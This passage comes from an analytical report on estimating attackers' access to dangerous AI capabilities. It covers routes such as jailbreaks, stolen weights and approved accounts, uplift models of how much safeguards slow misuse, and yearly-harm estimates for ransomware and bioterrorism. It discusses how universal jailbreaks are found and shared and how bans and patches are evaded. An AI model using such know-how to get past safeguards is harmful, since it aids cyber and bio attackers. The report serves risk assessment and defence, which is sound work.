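An ordinary account gives an attacker only what the safeguards let through, so unrestricted use requires both an account and a jailbreak. If a group can keep an account open with probability 0.9 and can then get past the safeguards with probability 0.2, this route contributes 0.18 to the chance of unrestricted access. It would be a serious error to count the account and the jailbreak as alternative routes, which would give 0.92.

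An attacker could also use an approved customer's account, for which the developer may have relaxed the safeguards. For most attackers this is more realistic than stealing the model's weights, because passwords are easier to steal. Evidence about the chance of such access includes the developer's identity checks, its records of compromised accounts, and tests in which its own staff try to register under false names. If 12 of 100 such attempts succeeded, the estimate would be 12% per attempt for applicants about as resourceful as the staff. Records of banned accounts are less informative because they count only the impostors the developer caught. A new identity check can make any of these figures obsolete within a day.

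### Approved access and restricted release

Some developers now withhold their models' most dangerous capabilities from the public and give them only to selected users. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework and the first time one of its models had reached it. OpenAI gave the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the more widely released version refuses advanced cyber requests. In November, it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a security research model available only to select customers.

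Restricting access divides the population into approved users and everyone else. For approved users, *a* is 1, and the question is how many of them would misuse the model. Everyone else has to break the public version's safeguards, steal the weights, or get in through an approved user. The chance of getting in through an approved user rises with the number of approved users. Suppose 50 organisations each give 20 employees access, and each of these 1,000 people has a 0.1% chance per year of abusing the account or losing control of it. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A given criminal group's chance of getting access this way is lower, because the failure has to benefit that group, although a single leak can reach many groups if someone passes it on.

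How much a restriction achieves depends on how capable the freely available models are. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, tested several on two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (November 2026), citing WIRED, a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download achieved 73%. On the harder network, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model achieved 21. If these results carry over to real attacks, keeping criminals away from the OpenAI model reduces their success only a little on easy targets and more on hard ones.

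Restrictions can also be short-lived. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai was limiting GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. By mid-October, Barry considered it the leading open-weight model for cyberattacks. An access estimate based on the August terms would apparently have been outdated in about two months. A delay still helps if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the model can find, since this lowers p1 for whoever obtains the model later.

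### Combining the routes

An attacker needs only one route to work, so the OR rule for attack techniques applies here too. For any number of independent routes:

**a = 1 − ∏(1 − aᵢ)**

Here aᵢ is the probability of success by route *i*, and ∏ means that the terms for all the routes are multiplied together. Take a syndicate over one year, with no open-weight model capable enough for its attack. Suppose its chance is 0.20 by a jailbreak (including the account it needs), 0.01 by stealing weights, 0.05 by using an approved customer's account and 0.02 by obtaining approval itself. Then:

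a = 1 − 0.80 · 0.99 · 0.95 · 0.98 = 0.26

If a rival company's model is also capable enough, and the syndicate has a 0.70 chance of getting past its safeguards, the total rises to 0.78. If the first developer halves its jailbreak figure to 0.10, the total falls only to 0.75, whereas without the rival it would have fallen from 0.26 to 0.17. Access depends mostly on the least protected model that is capable enough. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes the same point about the whole industry, since an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. But a cheap jailbreak matters only if the model behind it is capable enough, and FAR.AI's test didn't measure capability. Once a sufficiently capable model has open weights, its aᵢ is close to 1 for anyone able to run it, and the other routes hardly affect the total.

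Routes to access are usually not independent, because actors who are good at one tend to be good at others. Suppose 20% of groups are skilled and have a 0.80 chance of access by each of two routes, while the rest have a 0.05 chance by each. The average chance by each route is 0.20, so the formula for independent routes gives a 0.36 chance of access by at least one. Calculating the chance separately for the two kinds of group, then averaging by their shares, gives 0.27. Jailbreaks also link the chances of access to different models. Timm and colleagues found that some of their jailbreak techniques worked broadly across models and domains, so a group that has broken one model may have a head start on the next.

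Trying one route to access can also reduce the chance of success by another. A group that spends its budget trying to steal weights has less left for jailbreaks, and a clumsy attempt may alert the developer.

However the routes depend on each other, *a* is at least the largest aᵢ and at most their sum, capped at 1. For the syndicate, before the rival's model appeared, these limits were 0.20 and 0.28, so assuming independence made little difference. With three routes at 0.50 each, the limits are 0.50 and 1, so the formula's 0.875 is little more than a guess. An assessor should check these limits before spending time modelling the dependence.

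### Why published figures are rare

AISI's guidance on testing safeguards doesn't require a figure for *a*. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* introduces five principles, which *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* presents as a step-by-step plan. The developer states what its safeguards have to achieve, describes the safeguards it will use, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and justifies its conclusion that the evidence and the plan are enough. A developer can complete these steps and report that its safeguards meet their requirements without saying what share of attackers would get past them. Still, a requirement that names the actors and the capability provides most of the conditions an estimate of *a* needs, and the reassessment deals with evidence that goes out of date. AISI's *Making safeguard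 evaluations actionable* goes further and works through an example safety case, a structured argument that a system's safeguards are good enough.

Several things probably discourage developers from publishing an estimate. They can test their own safeguards but can't control, or even see, a rival's model or an open one, and those may account for most of the total chance of access. They also don't know how many would-be attackers gave up, or how many got past the safeguards unnoticed.

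Publishing an estimate also carries risks. A high figure invites criticism and perhaps lawsuits, and a breakdown by route would show attackers where to start. If someone shares a new jailbreak, a low figure may look wrong within weeks. Independent testers face some of the same difficulties. Timm and colleagues publish costs and rankings, leave estimates for different kinds of attackers to future work, and share the unredacted report only with governments, developers and established researchers who ask for it.

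An assessor can avoid some of these problems by publishing a range together with the conditions under which it applies. A range such as 0.2 to 0.5 means little without them. The assessor could specify, for example, that it applies to OC3 syndicates seeking unrestricted use of any model that solves exercise T, that it covers the six months from July 2026, and that it stops applying as soon as such a model has open weights.

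## Measuring access as time and effort

An access probability always depends on how much time and effort the attacker is assumed to spend. A syndicate that has a 0.20 chance of jailbreaking a model within a year would have a lower chance in a week, and with unlimited time its chance might approach 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, and says the company's classifiers make successful ones hard to produce. If so, much of a safeguard's value lies in delay, which a single value of *a* can't measure. A group that breaks in on day 1 of a 60-day attempt and a group that breaks in on day 55 both count as having access, but the second group has only five days left to use it.

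The same problem arises in research on protecting software from tampering. *Automatic Selection of Protections to Mitigate Risks Against Software Applications* (2025) describes models in which the attacker has infinite time, so every step of an attack succeeds. In these models, a protection that only slows attackers down has no effect. The paper's own model instead assigns each step a probability of success for a given amount of effort, and this probability is higher for more expert attackers.

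*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which measures how readily AI agents assist with illicit tasks, treats jailbreaks in a similar way. It counts how many strategies a tester tries before one works, and sets the count to infinity if none works within the budget. These counts give a discovery curve, which shows the probability of having found a jailbreak after one strategy, two strategies, and so on. Suppose testers eventually jailbreak two models on 60% of harmful tasks, but succeed with the first strategy on one model and only with the tenth on the other. The discovery curves would show that the second model took more effort to jailbreak, which the final success rates would not.

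Each point on a discovery curve is an access probability for a stated budget. The curve doesn't show how much a delay reduces the chance of a successful attack, because that depends on how long the attacker is willing to keep trying.

### The uplift model

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at AISI, describe an evaluation of safeguards in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. AISI describes it as a measure of how much safeguards slow down bad actors. The actors are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who try to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

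The model needs these inputs:

- *n*, the expected number of attempts per year, and *D*, the expected damage from a successful one;
- *f(t)*, the distribution of the time that actors will invest in an attempt;
- *p_none(t)*, the probability that an attempt of length *t* succeeds if the developer doesn't release the model;
- *p_pre(t)*, the same probability if the developer releases the model without safeguards;
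- *Q*, the number of harmful requests per day that an actor makes to the model without safeguards;
- *E(r)*, the total time an actor needs to get past the safeguards for *r* requests.

Experts estimate most of these quantities, using tests of the model's capabilities for p_pre and Q. The developer measures the evasion time E(r) with a red team. It gives the team members a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm, and records how many each member gets answered over time. A grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards).

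The remaining unknown is *p_post(t)*, the probability of success with safeguards in place. Without safeguards, an actor makes *r* requests in r/Q days. With them, the actor makes the same requests and reaches the same point in the attack, but E(r) days later:

**p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)**

The yearly risk is the number of attempts times the damage per success times the probability of success, averaged over the time that actors invest:

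**R = n · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

Using p_post in this formula gives the risk with the safeguarded model, and using p_none gives the risk without any model. The uplift is the difference between these two risks.

### One-off and per-request costs

Suppose Q is one request per day and p_pre rises by one percentage point for every 10 days of work. An actor who works for 60 days without safeguards has a 6% chance of success, and one who works for 15 days has a 1.5% chance.

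If the safeguards add half a day to each request, so that E(r) = r/2, each day's progress takes a day and a half. In 60 days the actor makes 40 requests and has a 4% chance of success, the same as in a 40-day attempt without safeguards. If the safeguards instead take 10 days of the actor's time once and none afterwards, the actor has 50 days left and a 5% chance of success.

| Time invested | No safeguards | Half a day per request | 10 days once |
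|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 30 days | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| 60 days | 6% | 4% | 5% |

A one-off delay of 10 days affects impatient actors most, while a per-request delay removes a third of everyone's progress. For an actor willing to spend t days, the two have the same effect when t/1.5 = t − 10, which is at 30 days. The one-off delay reduces the chance of success more for actors willing to spend less time than that, and the per-request delay reduces it more for those willing to spend longer.

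An actor only has to find a universal jailbreak once if it keeps working, but bans and patches force the actor to spend time regaining access. If the developer closes an actor's account after every six requests, and a new account takes three days to obtain, the bans add half a day per request on average. If the developer patches each jailbreak within a day, and the actor needs half a day to find another, the actor has to repeat that half-day search after every patch.

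Clymer and colleagues therefore adjust how the evaluation handles bans and daily patching. Constant bans would leave the red team little time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer only tells members when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores, based on a separate team's attempts to obtain new accounts. Daily patching would give the red team an unrealistic advantage. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could get every request answered before the next patch, whereas a real actor could use only a few answers per day. In the example evaluation, the developer therefore also patches after every three answered requests.

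Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks makes a related distinction. One score reflects how hard the technique is to obtain, which is roughly a one-time effort. Another reflects the effort of turning a known technique into a working attack, which an attacker may have to repeat. A third reflects how many tasks the technique works on, and so how much use an attacker gets from the one-time effort. Anthropic adds these scores to one for the capability gained, so a jailbreak that is hard to find but easy to use can get the same total as one that is easy to find but laborious to use, even though, according to the table, the two would suit different attackers.

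How much an evasion time matters depends on the length of the attempt. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. In the example, spending half a day once on evasion would lower the 60-day actor's chance only from 6% to 5.95%. Novices might need far longer than AISI's experts unless someone shares a jailbreak with them.

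### When evasion times vary or are unknown

E(r) is a random variable because some actors get past the safeguards sooner than others, and using its average can understate the risk. Suppose half of all actors already know a working jailbreak and the other half need 20 days to find one, so the average is 10 days. Actors with 60 days to spend succeed 5% of the time on average, the same as if everyone needed exactly 10 days. But of those with only 15 days, half succeed with probability 1.5% and the other half never get to use the model. If the model is their only help, that averages 0.75%, compared with 0.5% if everyone needed exactly 10 days. Clymer and colleagues keep a separate curve for each red-team member and combine them into a distribution, which preserves this variation if the red team is varied enough.

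Sometimes the red team doesn't succeed. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that testers had spent thousands of hours in total on Claude Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. That result gives a lower bound on the evasion time, but a weaker one than it seems. If the total was 3,000 hours and discoveries come at a constant rate, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one discovery per 1,000 hours. An equally skilled person working eight hours a day for 60 days would then have up to a 38% chance of finding a universal jailbreak.

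### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They say some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning any error overstates the risk.

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. A fixed number of attempts takes place each year, spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The model affects risk only through the time an attempt requires.
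5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, but spend more time evading them.
6. Novices aim for a fixed number of answered requests per day and gain little from more.

The straight line in the example breaks the two-week rule, because it gives a five-day attempt a 0.5% chance. If p_pre were zero for the first two weeks, either kind of delay would reduce the 15-day actor's chance to zero.

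The assumption that the number of attempts, *n*, is fixed is doubtful for criminals who attack repeatedly. The cyber report by Murray and colleagues includes an estimate of the effort needed to attack a small or medium-sized company. Half of all attempts fail after about one person-day, a quarter fail after five, and a quarter take ten and may succeed, for an average of 4.25 person-days. If a safeguard added one person-day to every attempt, a group with fixed working hours would make 19% fewer attempts. If a model halved the effort, the group could make twice as many. Holding *n* fixed ignores both effects, and it understates the risk when a model lets criminals make more attempts.

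The expected number of successes is the sum of each attempt's probability of success, even if the attempts are not independent. However, actors may share jailbreaks, which can cut the evasion time for all of them at once. To account for this, Clymer and colleagues let the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could.

Assuming that actors make the same requests in the same order leaves out their ability to skip the less useful ones. Suppose half of the requests each add 0.15 percentage points to the chance of success, and the other half each add 0.05, the same as a day's work without the model. Without safeguards, 60 requests still give 6%. If safeguards add half a day to each request, a sensible actor makes only the more useful requests and does the rest of the work unaided. Two days' progress then takes two and a half days, so the 60-day actor's chance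 is 4.8% rather than 4%.

Clymer and colleagues recommend setting the number of requests per day, Q, at an upper bound to be conservative. That works for the patching test, where a higher number means fewer patches and an easier task for the red team. In the equation, though, a higher Q lowers the estimated risk if evasion takes time for each request, so a low value is the cautious choice. With Q = 2 and half a day per request, each day's progress takes two days, and the 60-day actor's chance falls to 3%. If actors need only one request per day, the upper bound has understated the risk by a quarter.

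### Falling below the no-assistant curve

The equation for p_post doesn't include p_none, so p_post can fall below it. Suppose that without any model, the chance of success rises by half a percentage point every 10 days. The 15-day actor then has a 0.75% chance unaided, but only 0.5% with a model whose safeguards take 10 days to bypass. The equation therefore implies that releasing the model made this actor less dangerous, even though an actor who would do better without the model can choose not to use it.

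The error can reverse the conclusion of an assessment. The table gives the expected number of successes in 1,000 attempts, for two mixes of actors:

| | 900 of 15 days, 100 of 60 days | 500 of each |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 9.75 | 18.75 |
| Model without safeguards | 19.5 | 37.5 |
| Half a day per request | 13 | 25 |
| 10 days once, by the equation | 9.5 | 27.5 |
| 10 days once, if actors can do without the model | 11.75 | 28.75 |

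When most actors are 15-day actors, the equation gives the model that requires a one-off effort an uplift of −0.25 successes, which would mean that releasing it reduced misuse. The correct uplift is +2, all from the 60-day actors. The table also shows that requiring a one-off effort leads to fewer total successes when most actors are 15-day actors, while requiring effort for each request leads to fewer when half are 60-day actors.

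The repair is to use whichever is higher, the result of the equation or the chance without a model:

**p(t) = max(p_post(t), p_none(t))**

This assumes that actors know in advance whether the model is worth the effort. An actor who spends 10 of 15 days on a jailbreak and then gives up has five days left and a 0.25% chance of success. Some novices will surely make that mistake, and releasing the model lowers their chance of success, but a conservative assessment shouldn't rely on this effect.

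With this floor, strengthening safeguards beyond a certain point achieves nothing more. In the example, the model doubles an actor's speed, so safeguards that add one day to each request cancel the benefit. Adding five days instead would have no further effect on actors who know this, because they would already have stopped using the model.

The formula for the risk without a model contains a separate error. The May 2025 version uses p_pre, although the definitions call for p_none. As printed, the formula would make the uplift equal to the risk with safeguards minus the risk without safeguards, which can never be positive. For the first mix in the table, at half a day per request, the uplift would be 13 − 19.5 = −6.5 successes instead of 13 − 9.75 = 3.25. The accompanying text describes the calculation correctly, so this is probably a misprint, but anyone who copies the formula will get the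 wrong sign.

### The safety case and the sudden failure of safeguards

Clymer and colleagues use the uplift model in a safety case. The developer sets a threshold for expected harm and argues that its AI system won't exceed it. The argument has three main claims: that the system could raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along the one route studied, that the risk stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards remain and the developer follows certain policies, and that the safeguards will remain.

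The policies are to release a model only if its estimated risk is below the threshold, keep testing the safeguards after release, and correct a dangerous deployment within a month. The developer may do this by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. The developer also has to show that the red team is at least as capable and well resourced as the novices, that it has every incentive to succeed, and that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. For several of the supporting claims, including the claim that the six assumptions are conservative, the only evidence listed is expert assessment.

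A month may be too long if the safeguards fail suddenly. To check, Clymer and colleagues simulate many deployments in which novices begin attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, someone releases a universal jailbreak, and from then on the model behaves as if it had no safeguards. Actors partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster rate. For example, a 60-day actor who needs half a day per request has a 2% chance of success by day 30. If the jailbreak appears then, the remaining 30 days add three percentage points, for a total of 5% instead of 4%.

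In the published simulation, the risk levels off some months after release, climbs once the jailbreak appears, and passes the threshold three months later. The delay occurs because novices need a long time to carry out an attack even with the model's full help. Clymer and colleagues conclude that a response time of one month is short enough.

The three months come from illustrative parameters, so they don't apply to any actual model. A lower threshold or quicker attacks would shorten them. The developer's month to respond starts only when it notices the danger, which leaves two months for noticing. A jailbreak that circulates privately could go unnoticed for longer. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts, but a widely publicised one might well attract new actors, who would bring the date forward.

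Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 gives some idea of real response times. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, after Amazon researchers had found a way past some of its safeguards, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. So a developer can withdraw a model almost immediately and patch a known weakness in under three weeks. But the suspension followed a government order rather than the company's own policy. The technique was also minor, and according to Anthropic it exposed nothing that weaker models couldn't do. A universal jailbreak might take longer to fix.

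### Attacks that escape the argument

Adding time and effort to each request gives little protection against an attack that needs few requests. If each request takes half a day, three take a day and a half, which is little for someone with 60 days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to justify where a small number of requests can cause significant harm. A one-off delay still helps against such attacks if it is long compared with the time the actor has.

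If a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, a developer that takes a month to respond will be too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open question, and their model doesn't count attacks that take less than two weeks as attempts.

Much of cybercrime now seems to fall into this group, judging by how quickly Sperisen and colleagues' coding agent solved its hacking challenges. Requests per day is not a meaningful measure of access for an actor who gives an agent one instruction and leaves it to work. The uplift model suits a novice who needs months of advice for work done by hand, as in biology, much better than it suits an attacker whose agent does the work.

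Some harms can also come about in so many ways that no set of test requests represents them all. For these harms, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If the red team can't get help even with those tasks, it probably can't get help with the others.

### Recovering the yes-or-no split

The split between access and no access is a special case of the uplift model with the floor added. Suppose getting past the safeguards takes no time for a share *a* of actors and forever for the rest, however many requests they make. Actors with access then succeed with probability p_pre(t). The others do without the model and succeed with probability p_none(t). If *a* is the same for patient and impatient actors, averaging over the time they invest turns p_pre(t) into p1 and p_none(t) into p0, and the result is the full equation:

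P(success) = a · p1 + (1 − a) · p0

Without the floor, actors who never get past the safeguards would have no chance of success, and the result would be the product a · p1.

The yes-or-no form works better when access comes all at once and lasts, as with downloaded weights or an approved account. It also suits attacks so short that a delay of days amounts to a refusal, and cases where the evidence shows only whether a red team succeeded. The time-based form needs much more data, but it is worth the effort when attempts last weeks or months and evasion takes a substantial part of that time. Only the time-based form can compare a safeguard that is hard to break but only has to be broken once with one that an actor has to break again for every request.

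An assessor can combine the probability of access with the delay before it when some actors never gain access and others gain it late. Suppose 40% of actors with 60 days find a lasting jailbreak after 10 days of searching, and the other 60% don't try. Those who find it have a 5% chance of success and the rest have their unaided 3%, so the average is 0.4 · 5% + 0.6 · 3% = 3.8%. Treating the 40% as if they had access from the first day would raise their chance to 6% and the average to 4.2%. Ignoring the delay would overstate the uplift by half, at 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.8.

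## From one attempt to yearly harm

A 1% chance of success means little harm if one group tries once a decade, and a great deal if a thousand groups try every week. To get from one attempt to a year, an assessor multiplies four quantities:

**Expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success**

In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues work this out for ransomware attacks on smaller companies, on the assumption that AI gives the criminals no real help. They estimate 10 groups, 200 attempts a year by each, a probability of 0.064 of completing every step, and damage of about $0.8 million per success:

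10 · 200 · 0.064 · $0.8m = $102m

The figure of 10 groups is an estimate rather than a count. Murray and colleagues start from about 700 criminals or gangs that rent ransomware from its makers, and assume that 200 of them are ten-person syndicates. They then assume that 40% of these syndicates target companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups that do both get in through a vulnerable application. This leaves about nine groups, which they round to 10, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Varying only the number of groups across that range would put the yearly total anywhere from $10 million to $410 million.

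The damage is the victims' loss, which is much larger than the attackers' gain. It consists of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom. The ransom figure is an average over all victims, 30% of whom pay.

All these inputs are most likely values, and multiplying them doesn't give the expected harm if the uncertainty is lopsided. If 1, 10 and 40 groups were equally likely, the average would be 17 groups and the expected harm $174 million. Murray and colleagues therefore base their main results on simulations that draw each quantity many times from its whole range.

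### Access can change every factor

So far, access has changed only the probability of success. It may also let a group attack more often or go after richer victims. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who, in early 2025, used an AI coding agent to run an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in one month. Murray and colleagues assume that ten professionals make 200 attempts a year, which is also about 17 a month. One detected case can't establish a typical rate, but it suggests that an assessor who holds the number of attempts fixed could miss much of the uplift.

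The safest method is to calculate the yearly harm of an actor with access and of the same actor without it, and average the two:

**H = N · [a · k1 · p1 · D1 + (1 − a) · k0 · p0 · D0]**

Here N is the number of actors, k is the number of attempts each makes in a year, and D is the damage per success. As with p1 and p0, the 1 means with access and the 0 without.

For an example, take the 10 ransomware groups and give each a 0.30 chance of access. Assume that a group with access makes 300 attempts instead of 200 and succeeds with probability 0.10 instead of 0.064, while the damage stays at $0.8 million. (These changes are invented.) A group with access then causes $24 million of harm a year, and a group without it $10.24 million:

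10 · (0.30 · $24m + 0.70 · $10.24m) = $143.7m

Averaging each factor first gives a lower answer. The average number of attempts is 230 and the average probability of success is 0.0748, which would make the total $137.6 million and understate the uplift by 15%. The groups that attack more often also succeed more often, so multiplying the averages leaves out part of the harm.

The estimate also depends on whether *a* refers to groups or to attempts. In this example, 30% of groups have access, but they make 39% of attempts. If an assessor learned from attack records that a model was involved in 39% of attempts and entered 0.39 as the share of groups with access, they would overstate both that share and the uplift by a factor of 1.3.

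People who would attack only if they had a model need a separate line in the estimate. They add nothing to the baseline, so all the harm they do is uplift. If 100 amateurs would each cause $0.8 million of harm a year with access, and 5% of them get it, they add $4 million a year. That 5% has to be estimated for amateurs who would try if they could, and a survey of existing criminals wouldn't include them.

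### When full-access harm can be scaled down

Published estimates often assume that every attacker has access. It is tempting to adjust them with one number:

**H = baseline + a · (full-access harm − baseline)**

With full access, the 10 ransomware groups would cause $240 million in harm a year, compared with $102.4 million without any model. The shortcut multiplies only the difference by the 0.30 probability of access, giving $102.4m + 0.30 · $137.6m = $143.7 million, the same as the longer calculation. Multiplying the whole $240 million by 0.30 would give $72 million, less than the groups cause without any model.

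The shortcut is exact if everyone has access, which is roughly true when a developer publishes a model's weights, or if no one does. It is also exact if every actor has the same chance of access, or if the chances differ but are unrelated to how much extra harm each actor would do with the model.

Differences in skill usually break that condition. In an example with 1,000 actors and the access figures used earlier, 900 less skilled actors each have a 0.05 chance of access and 100 skilled actors each have a 0.60 chance, for an average of 0.105. The table compares two possible worlds. In both, giving everyone access would add $190 million of harm a year.

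| | Skilled actors gain most | Less skilled actors gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Extra harm per skilled actor with access | $1m | $0.1m |
| Extra harm per less skilled actor with access | $0.1m | $0.2m |
| Extra harm if everyone had access | $190m | $190m |
| Shortcut, using average access | $20m | $20m |
| Actual extra harm | $64.5m | $15m |

The shortcut gives less than a third of the true uplift in one world and overstates it by a third in the other, and the assessor can't tell from the totals which world applies. The assessor can fix this by applying the formula to each type of actor separately and adding the results, which requires a full-access estimate for each type.

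Scaling can also fail because defenders may respond differently when fewer attackers have access. The full-access figure is for a year in which every attacker has the model, and defenders would probably respond to such a year by patching faster or hiring more staff. If only a few attackers have access, defenders may not notice, and each of those attackers may do more harm than the full-access figure implies. Murray and colleagues leave out defenders' responses because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. This makes their full-access totals easier to scale down, but the totals may be too high.

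### Fifty actors and one leak

Expected harm is an average, so two situations with the same expected harm can carry very different risks. Suppose 50 actors each have a 0.02 chance of access and, if they get it, a 0.20 chance of succeeding at some attack during the year. None can succeed without access. The expected number of successes is 50 · 0.02 · 0.20 = 0.2.

If each actor gets access independently, perhaps by finding a separate jailbreak, each has a 0.004 chance of both getting access and succeeding. The probability of at least one success is:

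1 − (1 − 0.004)⁵⁰ = 0.18

Now let access depend on a single event, such as a leak of the model's weights or a published universal jailbreak, which serves all 50 actors or none. With probability 0.98 nothing happens. With probability 0.02 all of them have access, and at least one success is then almost certain:

0.02 · (1 − 0.80⁵⁰) = 0.02

| | Independent access | One leak for all |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes in the year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
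| Probability of at least one | 18% | 2% |
| Probability of five or more | about 2 in a million | about 2 in 100 |

With a common leak, a year with any attack is nine times less likely, but a year with many attacks is about 10,000 times more likely. If the leak happens, the expected number of successes is 10.

A company insuring against many small losses may care only about the expected number of successful attacks. A health service that can handle one attack at a time should worry far more about the common leak, because ten attacks at once could do more than ten times the damage of one. The expected harm then also differs, since the average damage per success is no longer the same. A regulator who has promised that no attack will happen this year would prefer the common leak.

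Most real cases lie between the two. If a leak that gives every actor access has a 1% chance of happening, and each actor otherwise has a separate chance of about 1% of gaining access, each actor's overall chance of access is still 2%. The probability of at least one success is then 10.5%.

Common access is also hard to estimate from experience. An observer who counted the actors with access each year would find none in 98 years out of 100 on average, and might conclude that *a* is zero. The estimate has to use evidence about the leak itself, namely how well the developer guards the weights and how soon someone is likely to release an equivalent open model.

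A leak of weights also gives actors access in later years. If the yearly chance of a first leak is 2% and nobody can get the weights back, the chance that the actors have the model by the fifth year is 9.6%. The expected number of successes in that year is 0.96, nearly five times the figure for the first year.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

In December 2025, SaferAI published estimates of all four factors for nine kinds of cyberattack, the fullest public attempt of this sort. The scenarios cover all five levels of attacker:

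| Attacker | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|
| Amateur (OC1) | Redirecting a company's invoice payments after phishing |
| Individual or very small group (OC2) | Stealing data with bought passwords; stealing passwords to sell |
| Criminal syndicate (OC3) | Flooding a company's systems with traffic; ransomware against a smaller company; ransomware against a larger one |
| Leading state agency (OC4) | Sabotaging a smaller power utility; sabotaging a larger one |
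| Top-priority state operation (OC5) | Espionage with malware that keeps changing its form |

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. One matched the best scores of October 2025 on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws that a model has to find, exploit or repair. The other was that of a hypothetical model that could do every task in both benchmarks.

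Human experts estimated the uplift for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine followed the malware pilot's procedure, but wrote their estimates in their own time.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. Some of this is expected, because the number of attackers has no upper limit like the 1 that caps a probability. But one expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline they had been shown, apparently because they overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI. With nine experts, slips like these can noticeably affect the result.

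For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked the values for implausible ones. To test the method, they also ran it on the scenario that the nine people had judged. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantities were up to 70% lower than the people's.

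Such gaps compound when the factors are multiplied. If a language model's estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were each half the experts', its total would be an eighth of theirs. In the comparison, the human experts sometimes expected an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the model's estimate. The estimates for the eight scenarios without human figures may therefore understate the uplift, though nobody knows whether the nine experts were closer to the truth.

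In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised expected yearly harm above the baseline. The rise was largest for the amateur's invoice fraud. The language model's stated reasons were that AI already helps write personal emails and research victims. Expected harm fell in the espionage scenario and in ransomware against larger companies, where the stated reason was that current AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found that the language model's ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the most likely value does not change, so part of the fall comes from how the language model expresses uncertainty.

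Most of the uplift came from extra attackers in some scenarios and from higher success rates or greater damage in others. Attempts per attacker never contributed most. For ransomware against smaller companies, for instance, the language model's estimate of the most likely number of groups rose from the baseline of 10 to about 12 with the best AI of the time and 18 with the hypothetical model. The number of attempts rose only from 200 to about 215 and 250, respectively.

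Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as which step of an attack AI helps with most. The ranges are too wide for the exact numbers to be reliable. For that ransomware scenario with the AI of October 2025, the language model's answers put 90% of the probability on a yearly harm between $9 million and $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200. The nine totals also can't be added up to give the world's cyber risk, because each covers only a small part of it.

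**All nine models assume that every attacker has complete access.** Murray and colleagues justify this by citing reports that even leading models could still be jailbroken, so determined attackers could reach most capabilities. That assumption was reasonable for a syndicate in 2025. It is less safe for an amateur, and the cost of jailbreaks has since come to vary widely between models, as FAR.AI's leaderboard showed. But access may still be close to complete for the amateur's invoice fraud, because a safeguard can hardly distinguish a fraudulent email to an accounts department from an ordinary one.

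The access factor proposed for later work has to multiply the uplift, which is the harm that AI adds. If it multiplied total harm, perfect safeguards on one company's model would reduce the estimated harm from all ransomware to zero.

### An epidemic started by a lone attacker

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has published two models that start from a stated capability and work out the yearly risk. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers attacks by one to five people, acting without a state or a terrorist organisation behind them, that cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. His model has six parameters:

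1. the number of people with a given level of training;
2. the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory;
3. the share who would be caught or stopped;
4. the share who would try in a given year;
5. the probability that an attack grows into an epidemic;
6. the number of deaths if it does.

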